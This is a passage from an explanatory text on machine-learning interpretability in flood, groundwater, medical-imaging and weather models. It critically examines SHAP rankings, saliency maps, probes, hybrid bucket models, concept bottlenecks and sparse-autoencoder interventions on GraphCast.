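An input's share also depends on which other inputs the model has, just as the weight on income in a linear model depends on whether the model includes debt. Ford, Brunner and colleagues (2026) designed their study around this problem in *Interpretable feature incorporation machine-learning framework for flood magnitude estimation*. They predicted the size of large winter floods on 134 UK rivers, training random forests on floods up to 2010 and testing them on floods from 2011 to 2021.

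They built the model in stages, starting with only latitude and longitude. Then they added the weather pattern over Britain on the day of the flood, the patterns on the three days before, fixed properties of the land, the day's rain and temperature, and finally the rain over the previous days. In a seventh version they removed the location and weather patterns, along with inputs that largely duplicated others.

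Location alone accounted for about two thirds of the variation in flood size (R² = 0.66). Latitude helps to identify the river, but it doesn't cause floods. Weather patterns generally added nothing, even though one stormy pattern was present on 19% of flood days. They might still help to predict whether a flood happens, but this study didn't test that because it included only flood days. R² was 0.84 with all the inputs and 0.83 for the reduced version.

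In that reduced version, SHAP ranked the aridity of the land first and the day's rain second. Aridity probably ranks first because it helps the model tell 134 rivers apart. It is a fixed number for each river, so it can't explain why one flood on a river was bigger than another, and its rank doesn't show that it matters more than rain for the size of a flood. The results for southwest England support this explanation of the ranking, since the regional model had an R² of 0.82 over all its rivers together but between −0.94 and 0.69 on individual rivers.

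The rankings also varied between regions, and rivers were only part of the reason. When the researchers removed duplicate inputs, they preferred to keep those with a clear physical meaning, and the inputs they removed couldn't appear in the ranking. Ford wrote about the work in *What machine learning can and cannot tell us about floods*, a post on a European Geosciences Union blog. Early in her doctorate, she had found that the most important inputs could change when she added predictors, changed the spatial scale or used a different interpretation method. She concludes that importance describes how useful an input is to one model in one setup, and doesn't rank what drives floods.

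### A claim based on tidy plots

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling*, predicted water levels at two wells in northwest China with an LSTM and a transformer, a network that weighs all the time steps in a sequence against one another. They conclude that the transformer is better in "accuracy, robustness, and interpretability", a fairly typical claim for an applied paper.

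The evidence for interpretability is a set of SHAP plots for 200 samples. The researchers write that at one well, the transformer's plot showed clearer and more stable effects of pumping and recharge, while the LSTM's contributions sometimes jumped. They don't quantify stability or report how the plots change when the networks are retrained. Rankings can change a lot on retraining, so a visible difference between two plots could easily be due to chance.

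Even if the difference is real, a tidy plot wouldn't make the transformer easier to understand. If the LSTM's response to pumping jumps, a jumpy plot shows it accurately. The transformer's response may be smoother, which could be a good thing, but nobody can follow the calculation in either network.

Chen and colleagues also say that both networks "correctly capture the core drivers and physical mechanisms". Their scenarios allow a better test of that claim than the SHAP plots. For these scenarios, they changed the amount of pumping, ran each network forward for two years and counted the days on which the water at the second well fell below a danger level.

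| Change in pumping | LSTM, days below the level | Transformer, days below the level |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 186 | 80 |
| −10% | 182 | 80 |
| +10% | 167 | 111 |
| +20% | 156 | 123 |

More pumping should mean more days of low water. The transformer predicts this, but the LSTM predicts fewer. Under the study's limit of 180 such days, the LSTM's predictions would allow farmers to pump 20% more but not 20% less. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than the transformer at this well, with an R² of 0.989 against 0.986.

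The results for recharge, the water that soaks back into the ground, are stranger. At the same well, both networks predicted more days of low water when recharge was 20% higher than when it was 20% lower. The text describes the opposite for the LSTM, so the rows may be mislabelled. If the rows are right, neither network has captured the mechanism at this well.

In the scenarios, the transformer at least gets the direction of pumping's effect right, which is some reason to prefer it and to trust its forecasts a little more. This evidence came from changing an input and rerunning the network.

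### Heat maps on medical images

For images, researchers usually show attributions as a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of a picture that contribute most to a prediction. On a chest X-ray, the map might highlight a shadow on one lung. The simplest kind shows how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular method in medicine, highlights larger regions based on a late layer of the network.

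*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two basic checks. One replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, a layer at a time. The other trains a network on images with shuffled labels. Both changes destroy the link between the images and their correct labels, so a map that explains the network should change. The simple sensitivity maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation produced much the same maps even when many layers were random, because it mostly traces the edges in the picture. A doctor could find such a map convincing, since the outline of a lung is a sensible thing to highlight.

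*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared the output of seven saliency methods with outlines radiologists drew around ten kinds of abnormality. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods located the abnormalities less well than a separate group of radiologists. The gap was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

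This comparison measures plausibility. When a map misses the abnormality, the method may have failed, or the network may have based its prediction on something else, such as a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays. In the second case the map correctly shows what the network used. The randomisation checks are better evidence about faithfulness, but they are a weak test, because a map can change when the network changes and still highlight the wrong pixels.

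Maps of single pixels have also done badly in other tests on images. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, all the methods were close to guessing on images, including those that had done well on tabular data. Krishna and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.001) between the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. SHAP and LIME agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.90, when they scored larger patches. Some agreement is expected, because both methods hide patches and measure how the output changes. None of these images were medical scans, and single pixels are a hard test because changing one rarely matters much. Still, these results give radiologists little reason to rely on the fine detail of a map.

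### What attributions are still good for

Attributions can be useful when they only have to suggest where to look. Suppose SHAP ranks the patient's record number first in a model that predicts pneumonia. The exact size of the attribution hardly matters, because a record number shouldn't help at all. Someone can check the data and might find that one ward numbered its patients consecutively, so the number identifies the ward. If the ranking is misleading, the check wastes only an afternoon.

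Monitoring is a similar use. A lender may wait months to learn whether new borrowers repay, so it can't measure the model's accuracy straight away. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes tracking the distribution of attributions. If income accounts for much more of the predictions than it did during training, the lender should find out why. The applicants may have changed, or a supplier may have started sending income in different units.

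Attributions can also suggest scientific hypotheses, provided they can be checked against something else. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling*, simulated water moving through the soil of a small Chinese watershed and trained an LSTM to predict the movement at 3,203 points. They calculated SHAP values for each point during a storm and sorted the points into three groups by how the values changed over time. The groups corresponded to three areas in the simulation: the wet ground along the channel, the banks that became saturated during the rain, and the drier hillslopes. On the banks, the importance of soil moisture rose sharply about two hours after the rain began, around the time the stream rose. Grouping the points by soil moisture itself gave no comparable result.

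The match is encouraging because the simulation's map of the wet areas didn't come from SHAP. But the researchers chose three groups partly because three represented the watershed well, which made a match more likely. The SHAP results also cover only one storm. The researchers could test the idea properly by fixing the method in advance and applying it to other storms, ideally in a watershed with soil moisture sensors.

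## Internal states named after real quantities

Feature attributions connect a model's inputs to its output and leave out everything in between. Hydrologists often go further and claim that some quantity inside a model is soil moisture, snow or groundwater. To support such a claim, they usually either search a trained network for a quantity they already know or build a model from parts that have physical names from the start.

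### Finding soil moisture in a streamflow network

An LSTM carries a list of numbers, called its cell state, from one day to the next, and its training doesn't assign a meaning to any of them. In *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, Wang and Gupta describe these numbers as abstract features that researchers can link to physical quantities only through extra analysis.

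One such analysis uses a *probe*, a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from another model's internal state. *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (Lees, Reece and colleagues, 2022) applies probes to an LSTM that predicts the flow of 669 British rivers. The LSTM's inputs were daily rain, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, plus 21 fixed properties of each catchment. Its only training target was streamflow, and it received no data on soil moisture or snow depth.

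The probe is a weighted sum:

ŝ = b + w<sub>1</sub>c<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>c<sub>2</sub> + ... + w<sub>64</sub>c<sub>64</sub>

c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>64</sub> are the 64 numbers in the cell state on one day, and ŝ is the estimated soil moisture that day. The researchers ran the trained LSTM through the weather record and saved its cell state for every day. Then, without changing the LSTM, they fitted the weights and the constant *b* with a regression that shrinks uninformative weights to zero. Earlier work such as *NeuralHydrology* had matched single memory cells to the snowpack, but a network can spread one quantity over many cells, and a weighted sum can recover it. The same weights were used for all 669 catchments, so the probe could succeed only if the network stored the information in much the same way everywhere.

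It mostly did succeed. The median correlation with the reference data was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three soil layers in the top metre, and 0.77 for the layer below. For snow it was 0.84, in the 33 catchments that get a meaningful amount of it. (The paper takes this to mean that the probe explains 84% of the variation in snow. The right figure is the square of the correlation, about 71%.)

A regression with 64 numbers to choose from might track soil moisture by luck, or because so much in Britain follows the seasons. Lees and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In one, they paired the cell states from each catchment with the soil moisture of a different catchment. In the other, they shifted the cell states by 180 days. They fitted the probe again each time and got these median correlations:

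| Soil layer | Correct pairing | Wrong catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

(The paper's appendix, where these figures appear, gives slightly different values for the correct pairing than the main text.)

All the correlations fell, which Lees and colleagues take as evidence that the information is specific to the place and the date. That seems right, but the middle column also shows that a high correlation can mean little. A probe that reads the wrong catchment still reaches 0.76, because soil across Britain gets wetter and drier at about the same times. Reading the right catchment raises this to 0.90.

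Neither control compares the network with its own inputs. Soil gets wetter when it rains and drier when water evaporates, so recent rainfall minus evaporation would probably correlate well with soil moisture too. One could fit the same regression to that difference, or to the cell states of an untrained LSTM. The gap between those results and 0.90 would show how much the network had learned from streamflow.

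The reference data have a similar weakness. There are no long records of average soil moisture across a whole catchment, so Lees and colleagues used ERA5-Land, a simulation of the land surface driven by reconstructed weather. The simulation doesn't use soil moisture measurements directly, so the probe's high correlations show that two models with similar weather inputs agree. The probe's median correlation with satellite-based estimates was only 0.64. But the median correlation between those estimates and ERA5-Land was just 0.50, so errors in the reference data could also explain a low score.

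The probe also captured changes in soil moisture much better than the overall level. In a catchment with unusually dry soil, the estimates rose and fell at the right times but stayed centred on the British average. Giving each catchment its own constant largely corrected the level, and so did replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network. But a more flexible probe can compute more of the estimate itself, so its success is weaker evidence about the LSTM.

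Lees and colleagues conclude that the LSTM gets "the right results for physically plausible reasons", but a probe can't establish that. It shows that the cell state contains information about soil moisture. The network might make little use of that information when predicting flow, and pulse tests on other accurate LSTMs have found implausible responses to warmth.

### Letting a network run a water-balance model

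Conceptual models in hydrology treat a catchment as a few stores of water, known as buckets, with equations for the flows between them. A common hybrid keeps the buckets and uses a neural network to set their parameters. People often describe these hybrids as interpretable because each bucket has a name, such as soil or groundwater. *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the buckets still represent what they are named after when a network sets their parameters.

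Their conceptual model has five stores. One holds snow, one holds water in the upper soil, and the other three release water to the river quickly, moderately or slowly. Eight parameters control the flows. When the model runs alone, each river has one fixed set of parameters. In the hybrid, an LSTM takes the past year of weather as input and outputs new parameter values for every day. The hybrid, like the LSTM that Lees and colleagues probed, trains only on the streamflow of British rivers.

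Two of the equations show how much freedom this gives the network. A simple bucket releases water at the rate

q = s / k

where *s* is the water in the bucket and *k* is a parameter measured in days. With 100 mm of water and *k* fixed at 50, the bucket releases 2 mm a day. In one of the experiments, the network could set *k* anywhere from 1 to 500, so it could get any flow between 0.2 mm and 100 mm out of the same bucket on the same day. The bucket can't release more water than it holds, but the network has great control over when the water comes out.

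The soil store works differently. The share of incoming water that passes through it is

(s / s<sub>max</sub>)<sup>β</sup>

where s<sub>max</sub> is the store's capacity. Suppose the store holds 100 mm, its capacity is 200 mm and β is 2. Then a quarter of the incoming water passes through. If the network lowers the capacity to 125 mm for one day, the share rises to 64%. The soil is no wetter than before, yet it lets through more than two and a half times as much water.

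If the network can work around the buckets in this way, it should also work with badly designed ones. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues built two such designs. One replaces the whole conceptual model with a single bucket, which leaves out almost every process that hydrologists consider important. The other, named "NonSense", is deliberately implausible. It has no quick path to the river, and rain has to pass through the slow store and the moderate store before it reaches the upper soil.

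They scored each structure by its median NSE. An LSTM with no buckets scored 0.87. They also compared each hybrid's soil store with ERA5-Land soil moisture, which none of the models had trained on.

| Structure | NSE with fixed parameters | NSE with a network | Soil store's correlation with reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
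| Implausible model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The single bucket slightly outperformed the sensible model, although the researchers had expected it to limit the network's performance. The network also improved the implausible model enough to make it more accurate than the sensible model with fixed parameters on 60% of the rivers. Training had reduced the release times of its two misplaced stores to the lowest values allowed, so that water would pass through them quickly. The researchers think wider limits might have raised its score further.

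Dams and water withdrawals could put the conceptual model at a disadvantage, since it cannot represent them. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 nearly natural rivers with catchments large enough for daily data. The fixed model again scored 0.76, and the three hybrids scored 0.87, 0.88 and 0.82, in the order of the table.

So a hybrid's accuracy is poor evidence for its structure. The last column of the table is a bigger problem for calling the store "soil moisture". The sensible hybrid reached a correlation of 0.86 with data the model had never seen, but the implausible one reached 0.85. If the paper had reported only the sensible hybrid, its correlation would have looked like excellent support for the name.

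The researchers explain that soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which all three hybrids receive as inputs. Almost any store that fills when it rains and empties when water evaporates will rise and fall with soil moisture. A high correlation can therefore come from the shared inputs, and doesn't show that the structure is right. A better measure of support would be how much the correlation exceeds that of a structure everyone agrees is wrong, which in this case is 0.01.

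Correlation is also a lenient test, because it ignores how much water a store holds and can be high when only the seasonal pattern is right. A stricter comparison might have distinguished the three structures. It could, for example, subtract the usual value for each date and check whether the store is unusually dry in the same weeks as the soil.

### In defence of the buckets

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues answer "Partially" when they ask whether the network compromises the model's physical interpretability. The best evidence that the names keep some meaning is that the soil store in the sensible hybrid had a median correlation of 0.96 with the same store in the fixed model. The network could have made the soil store behave differently, but the store mostly behaved as the designers intended. Some of that correlation must come from the weather the two models share, and the same comparison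 for the implausible model would help to show how much.

They also looked at how the parameters changed over time. For one river, the parameters of the soil store followed the seasons, rising in dry periods so that less water got through. For another, most of the parameters jumped around from day to day. There, the network had raised the NSE from 0.73 to 0.90, an improvement four times as large as for the first river. The researchers reason that a perfect conceptual model would need no changes to its parameters, so rapid changes suggest that the network is making up for something the buckets lack. This check is easy to do, and papers on hybrid models could report it for every river.

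The hybrid also scored below zero on 44 rivers, compared with three for the plain LSTM. The fixed conceptual model did badly on most of those 44 too, which suggests errors in the rainfall or evaporation data. An LSTM can correct for a rain gauge that reads too low because it doesn't have to conserve water, but a model that does has to work with the amount it receives.

Adding more buckets would leave less for the network to do. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because a model with many stores and flexible flows between them starts to resemble an LSTM. They found no considerable advantage over a plain LSTM, apart from easy access to quantities such as soil moisture. The probe had already provided that access, reaching a median correlation of 0.90 on the same rivers and reference data without any buckets.

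Another option is to remove the network's daily control. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, used AI agents to help refine a conceptual model one process at a time. The resulting model has 14 internal states and 35 fixed parameters per catchment. On 602 British rivers, its median NSE was 0.863, against 0.869 and 0.862 for two kinds of LSTM. On 505 Australian rivers not used in its development, it scored 0.778, against 0.762 and 0.753 for the LSTMs. Combinations of three LSTMs still scored slightly higher than the equivalent combination of Xia's models.

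This weakens the main argument for letting a network change the parameters every day, which was that conceptual models were much less accurate without one. With fixed parameters, a store also has to follow the same rules in June and January. But Xia's accuracy scores are for streamflow, so they don't show that the 14 states match real stores of water, which would require separate data on the states.

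### Networks that conserve water

Wang and Gupta designed the *mass-conserving perceptron* to have interpretable states without giving up the flexibility of a neural network. It is a small unit that works much like an LSTM cell but obeys a water balance:

X<sub>t+1</sub> = X<sub>t</sub> + U<sub>t</sub> − O<sub>t</sub> − L<sub>t</sub>

Tomorrow's storage X<sub>t+1</sub> is today's storage plus incoming water U<sub>t</sub>, minus the outflow O<sub>t</sub> and the loss L<sub>t</sub>, which is mostly evaporation. The learned gates set the fraction of the storage that leaves by each route. If a unit holds 100 mm, receives 10 mm of rain, and has an outflow gate of 0.05 and a loss gate of 0.02, it releases 5 mm to the river, loses 2 mm to the air and ends the day with 103 mm.

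Unlike an LSTM's cell state, this storage has a unit, and every millimetre of water is accounted for. This makes the model more interpretable and justifies calling X a quantity of water, but it doesn't show where in the catchment that water is.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 513 American catchments in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*. They built a unit whose storage represents the snowpack and trained it in two ways. They scored it on a version of the Kling–Gupta efficiency in which always predicting the average scores about 0.

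The unit had a median score of 0.95 for snow in snowy catchments when it was trained on snow data. When it was trained on streamflow, it predicted streamflow fairly well, with a median score of 0.78 across all catchments. But its median score for snow in the snowy catchments was negative, which means that assuming an average snowpack every day would have been more accurate in a typical snowy catchment. The equations and the label were the same in both cases, but the storage behaved like snow only when the training data included snow.

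Wang and colleagues say the storage in the streamflow version becomes "informational", meaning it helps predict flow without tracking the real snowpack. Training on snow and streamflow together produced a trade-off between the two. A model with separate snow and soil stores did better. They trained its snow store on snow data before training the whole model on streamflow, and the store kept some of its skill, mainly in snowy catchments.

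Flows can have misleading names too. In a version with no snow store, the researchers added a gate that let water enter or leave the catchment underground, which raised the median streamflow score from 0.72 to 0.76. In many catchments, especially snowy ones, the gate mostly added water. The researchers suggest that it was compensating for the missing snow store. A reader who took the gate's label literally would conclude that mountain catchments draw in a lot of groundwater from their neighbours.

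Wang and Gupta (2026) are more cautious about names in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, a follow-up on the same 513 catchments. They write that readers shouldn't take stores trained on streamflow for literal snow and soil. They compared models with a prescribed path from snow to soil to river against looser networks made of the same units. The two approaches produced the same number of stores in about 75% of catchments but the same detailed design in only 34%. Going from one store to two raised the median score from 0.83 to 0.89, while allowing five brought it only to 0.90.

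Streamflow records therefore seem to contain decent information about how many separate stores a model needs, but much less about what those stores represent. Wang and Gupta recommend testing the stores against data on snow, soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation.

Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*. They started with a single mass-conserving unit, named its storage soil water, and added processes one at a time, such as a limit on how fast rain can soak in. On 15 American catchments, the best version had a median score of about 0.77, compared with 0.80 for an LSTM. They also plotted how much water the unit releases at each level of wetness. Most of the curves stay low when the soil is dry and climb as it fills, which resembles how water moves through real soil. An LSTM has no comparable curve for a hydrologist to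 examine and dispute.

But the resemblance is partly built in, because the researchers chose an S-shaped function of wetness for the gate. Another result also looks suspicious. Letting water drain from the bottom of the soil raised the score in the snow-dominated catchments by 0.38, a very large improvement. Farmani and colleagues interpret the drainage as delayed release and underground storage during the snow season. But their model has no snow store, so the drainage could be compensating for that, much as the underground exchange apparently did in the larger study. There were only three snow-dominated catchments, and the scores are for streamflow, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

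### Diagnoses built on named findings

Medical researchers use a similar design called the *concept bottleneck model*. One network predicts a list of findings from an image, each of which a doctor would recognise. A second, simpler model then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 and tried the design on knee X-rays, predicting the severity of arthritis from findings such as bone spurs.

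The names in these models have better support than those of most hydrological stores. Doctors have labelled the findings in the training images, so researchers can check directly how often the network is right about a bone spur. A doctor who disagrees with a finding can also correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. Both advantages depend on the second model receiving only the findings, but it often receives other information too.

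This problem, called *leakage*, arises because the first network usually passes on a probability between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. In an invented example, 100 of 200 knees have bone spurs. Sixty of those 100 have severe arthritis, and none of the knees without spurs do. Anyone who knows only whether a knee has spurs can get at most 160 of the 200 diagnoses right, or 80%, by calling every knee with spurs severe.

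Now suppose the X-rays also show how narrow the joint is, which isn't on the list of findings but reveals which cases are severe. The network can output 0.95 for knees with spurs and severe arthritis, 0.75 for knees with spurs and mild arthritis, and 0.1 for the rest. Any value above 0.5 counts as "spurs present", so all 200 findings are correct. The second model learns to call a knee severe if the value is above 0.85, and also gets all 200 diagnoses right.

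The doctor sees that the model found bone spurs and diagnosed severe arthritis, but the model actually separated severe cases from mild ones by the width of the joint. Joint width is a sensible thing to use. But the model could rely in the same way on a label that a specialist clinic prints on its X-rays, and the doctor would see exactly the same explanation.

Leakage also means that a doctor's accurate correction can make the diagnosis wrong. Say the network misses a small spur in a knee with mild arthritis and outputs 0.3. The doctor notices the spur and changes the value to 1. Since 1 is above 0.85, the model now wrongly diagnoses severe arthritis.

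Training the two parts together encourages leakage, because slightly adjusting the probabilities improves the diagnosis and barely reduces the accuracy of the findings. Training them one after the other reduces leakage but may not prevent it. Large spurs are easier to see and may be more common in severe cases, so the network's confidence can carry information about severity even if nobody trained it to.

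Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that learned concepts carry information beyond their definitions, and that the natural remedies don't fully remove it. The simplest remedy is to round each probability to yes or no. In the knee example, this brings the accuracy back to 80%, which is what the findings can support.

Few developers will want to give up that much accuracy. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced the problem partly to lists of findings that leave out something the diagnosis needs. They proposed a separate channel for the missing information, so that the model doesn't have to encode it in the findings, and they let the prediction of one finding depend on the others. These changes recovered most of the lost accuracy and made corrections work much better.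 A doctor still can't read the extra channel because it has no name, but everyone can see that it exists, and researchers can measure how much the diagnosis depends on it.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) tries to measure leakage directly, using scores for how much extra information the concepts carry about the diagnosis and about one another. It reports that these scores predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts. A rougher check, which needs no new theory, is to train the second model on the doctors' own labels and compare its accuracy with the original's. If the network's imperfect findings lead to better diagnoses than the doctors' findings do, they probably carry extra information.

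The daily parameters in a hybrid streamflow model play much the same role as these shaded probabilities. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues note that the LSTM can pass information to the buckets only through these parameters, so the parameters have to carry any information the buckets are missing.

### Flood concepts without labels

Concept bottlenecks need labelled concepts, and nobody has labelled millions of days of river data as snowmelt or flash flood. *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction* (Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman, 2026) derives the labels from a trained LSTM instead, then uses *distillation*, which means training a simpler model to imitate a more complicated one.

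They started with an LSTM that predicts flow in 5,203 basins around the world, and took the 10% of days with the highest flow in each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate SHAP values for each of these days, covering a year of weather and 51 fixed properties of the basin.
2. Summarise the values for the weather by how large they are, which way they push the prediction, when they occur and how concentrated they are in time.
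3. Sort the days into six groups with similar summaries, and give each group a name, such as "Delayed Snowmelt" or "Convective Flash Flood".
4. Train a small network to read the probability of each group from the LSTM's internal state, then predict the flow as a weighted sum of the six probabilities. The weights depend on the fixed properties of the basin.

The simpler model's predictions had a median NSE of 0.70 when scored against the LSTM's predictions. This measures how well it imitates the LSTM, which scored about 0.60 against observations from real rivers. Using the same weights in every basin lowered the imitation score to 0.25. An ordinary neural network, which is less readable, had an imitation score of 0.60 with the same six probabilities and basin properties.

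Naming these groups is a weaker claim than the one Lees and colleagues made. Soil moisture and snow are among this LSTM's inputs, so "Delayed Snowmelt" describes a pattern of inputs the network relied on, and doesn't mean it worked out the snowpack itself. Levinkopf and colleagues call the names "candidate" labels, and a hydrologist on the team checked them against sample days from each group. The groups also inherit SHAP's weaknesses, and it would be worth checking whether retraining the LSTM produces the same six.

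Levinkopf and colleagues argue that the imitation score shows the six concepts are enough to reconstruct the LSTM's reasoning. The model's structure gives some reason to doubt this. Within one basin the weights never change, so only the six probabilities can distinguish one flood from another. If each day belonged entirely to one concept, the model could predict only six different flows for that basin. Any finer distinction between a moderate flood and a disastrous one has to come from how the probability is divided among the concepts, as in the knee example.

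The researchers guard against one source of leakage by training the network that assigns the concepts first, then keeping it fixed while the rest of the model learns to predict flow. But that network's confidence may still vary with the size of the flood. Rounding each day to its most likely concept and measuring the imitation score again would show how much this matters. Until someone does that, an emergency planner who sees "90% convective flash flood" can't assume the number describes only the type of flood, because the model may also be using it to set the flood's size.

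## Understanding the computation and understanding the world

Papers that report the "mechanisms" a model has learned often merge two claims that need separate evidence. One is about how the model computes its predictions, and the other is about how the river, body or market being modeled works.

The pneumonia models described earlier show that either kind of understanding is possible without the other. Caruana and colleagues could follow their additive model's whole calculation, but that calculation didn't explain why patients with asthma survived more often. Suppose they had only an unreadable neural network. They could notice that it predicted a lower risk for these patients and check hospital records for where they were treated. If they found that early intensive care had improved these patients' survival, they would have learned something true about pneumonia without knowing which parts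 of the network lowered the predicted risk.

### Three kinds of evidence about a computation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort claims about the inside of a network. The paper's examples come from language models, but the scale works for any network. For example, an LSTM that predicts flow *y* might have a memory cell whose value *h* rises and falls with the snowpack.

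*Association* means that two things vary together. For example, the cell's value *h* is high when the snow is deep, or knowing *h* helps in guessing the predicted flow *y*, so *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*). Probes provide evidence of association, which supports the claim that one can read the snowpack from the cell, but not the claim that the network uses the cell to predict flow.

*Intervention* means setting the cell to a chosen value *h*′ and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Researchers then examine *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)), where "do" marks an imposed value. If setting the cell to zero lowers the predicted spring flow, they can say that changing this cell changes the prediction under the conditions they tested. They can't call it *the* snowmelt mechanism, because other cells might have the same function, and they can't assume the effect would be the same in another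 climate.

A *counterfactual* claim is about a single case. For example, if the network predicted a flood on 12 April, the claim might be that it would not have done so if the cell had held half its value that day. The same claim may not hold for other forecasts.

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. The third level is especially hard to reach with patients, since nobody can treat the same person twice from the same starting point. One can rerun a network's forecast for 12 April with the cell altered, but Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about networks unverifiable at present, partly because one has to specify what stays fixed. If the cell also carries information about temperature, halving it doesn't show what would have happened with half as much snow.

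### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues then compared the methods used in 50 papers on the insides of neural networks with the wording of the papers' claims. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, picked out 186 claims and assigned one level to each claim's method and one to its wording. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" or "the circuit" as the third level. People wrote the definitions and reviewed worked examples. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

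Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supported. In 76 claims the gap was one level, typically because a paper reported intervening on some components and then called those components "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two levels, as when a paper reports training a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" something.

Seven language models then rated the same claims independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. The threshold for substantial agreement, set in advance, was 0.6, so the ratings of wording fell short. All seven agreed on the wording of only 34% of the claims.

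Joshi and colleagues say the robust conclusion is that 47% to 54% of claims use language that is too strong. The lower figure doesn't count conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as too strong. The range should probably be wider. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34% of the claims and Mistral Large in 66%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found one in only 42% when given a fixed prompt. People adjudicated only about 25 of the claims, too few to settle which model was right.

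The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", one of its key words. Its rating guide puts the word at the third level, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Under the checklist's reading, many of the two-level gaps would disappear. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could misunderstand a claim, and that their results don't show that the underlying findings are unreliable. The papers they studied came from machine learning and language-processing research, so the rate may be quite different in hydrology or medicine.

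### Strengthening a hurricane from the inside

Some of the most detailed interventions on an Earth science model were made on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours. Internally, it represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points with 512 numbers at each. Individually, these numbers rarely match anything a meteorologist would recognise.

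MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for more meaningful units with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers **v** at each point as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

**v** ≈ α<sub>1</sub>**w**<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>**w**<sub>2</sub> + ... + α<sub>4096</sub>**w**<sub>4096</sub> + **b**

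Each pattern **w** is called a feature, α is its strength, and **b** is a constant. At most 32 of the 4,096 strengths can be nonzero at any point. The autoencoder learns the dictionary without labels, so the researchers compared the features with a map of known tropical cyclones afterwards. The best match, feature 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect and both missed cyclones and false alarms lower the score. The best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01.

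So far the evidence shows only an association. To intervene on the feature, MacMillan and Ouellette reran the forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021, and multiplied the feature's strength by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step for ten days. Higher factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure at the storm's centre, but its path stayed roughly the same. At a factor of 1.5, the storm became unrealistically strong in physical terms.

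They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward push of the pressure gradient roughly balances the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the wind circling it, and f depends on latitude. The researchers calculated the wind speed that the altered pressure field implied, and for moderate changes it matched the altered wind. The feature therefore changed the wind speed and the pressure together. MacMillan and Ouellette note that the later layers of a network can sometimes repair a disturbed state, so the match might come from the rest of GraphCast and be weak evidence about the feature.

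Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which isn't among GraphCast's inputs. The researchers say they found only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, so a feature that tracked the time of year at high latitudes could show a similar pattern.

### A feature that matters and has no physical meaning

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, continued this work with better controls. They chose one feature that is active where convection (the rise of warm, moist air) is strong and another that is active where air near the surface is rotating. They changed each feature's strength *f* near seven rapidly intensifying storms:

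*f*′ = *f* + (α − 1) max(*f* − *f*<sub>normal</sub>, 0)

In this formula, the researchers choose α, and *f*<sub>normal</sub> is the feature's usual strength at that place and time of year without a storm. If the normal strength is 2 and the storm has raised it to 6, setting α to 0 brings it back to 2, and setting α to 2 raises it to 10.

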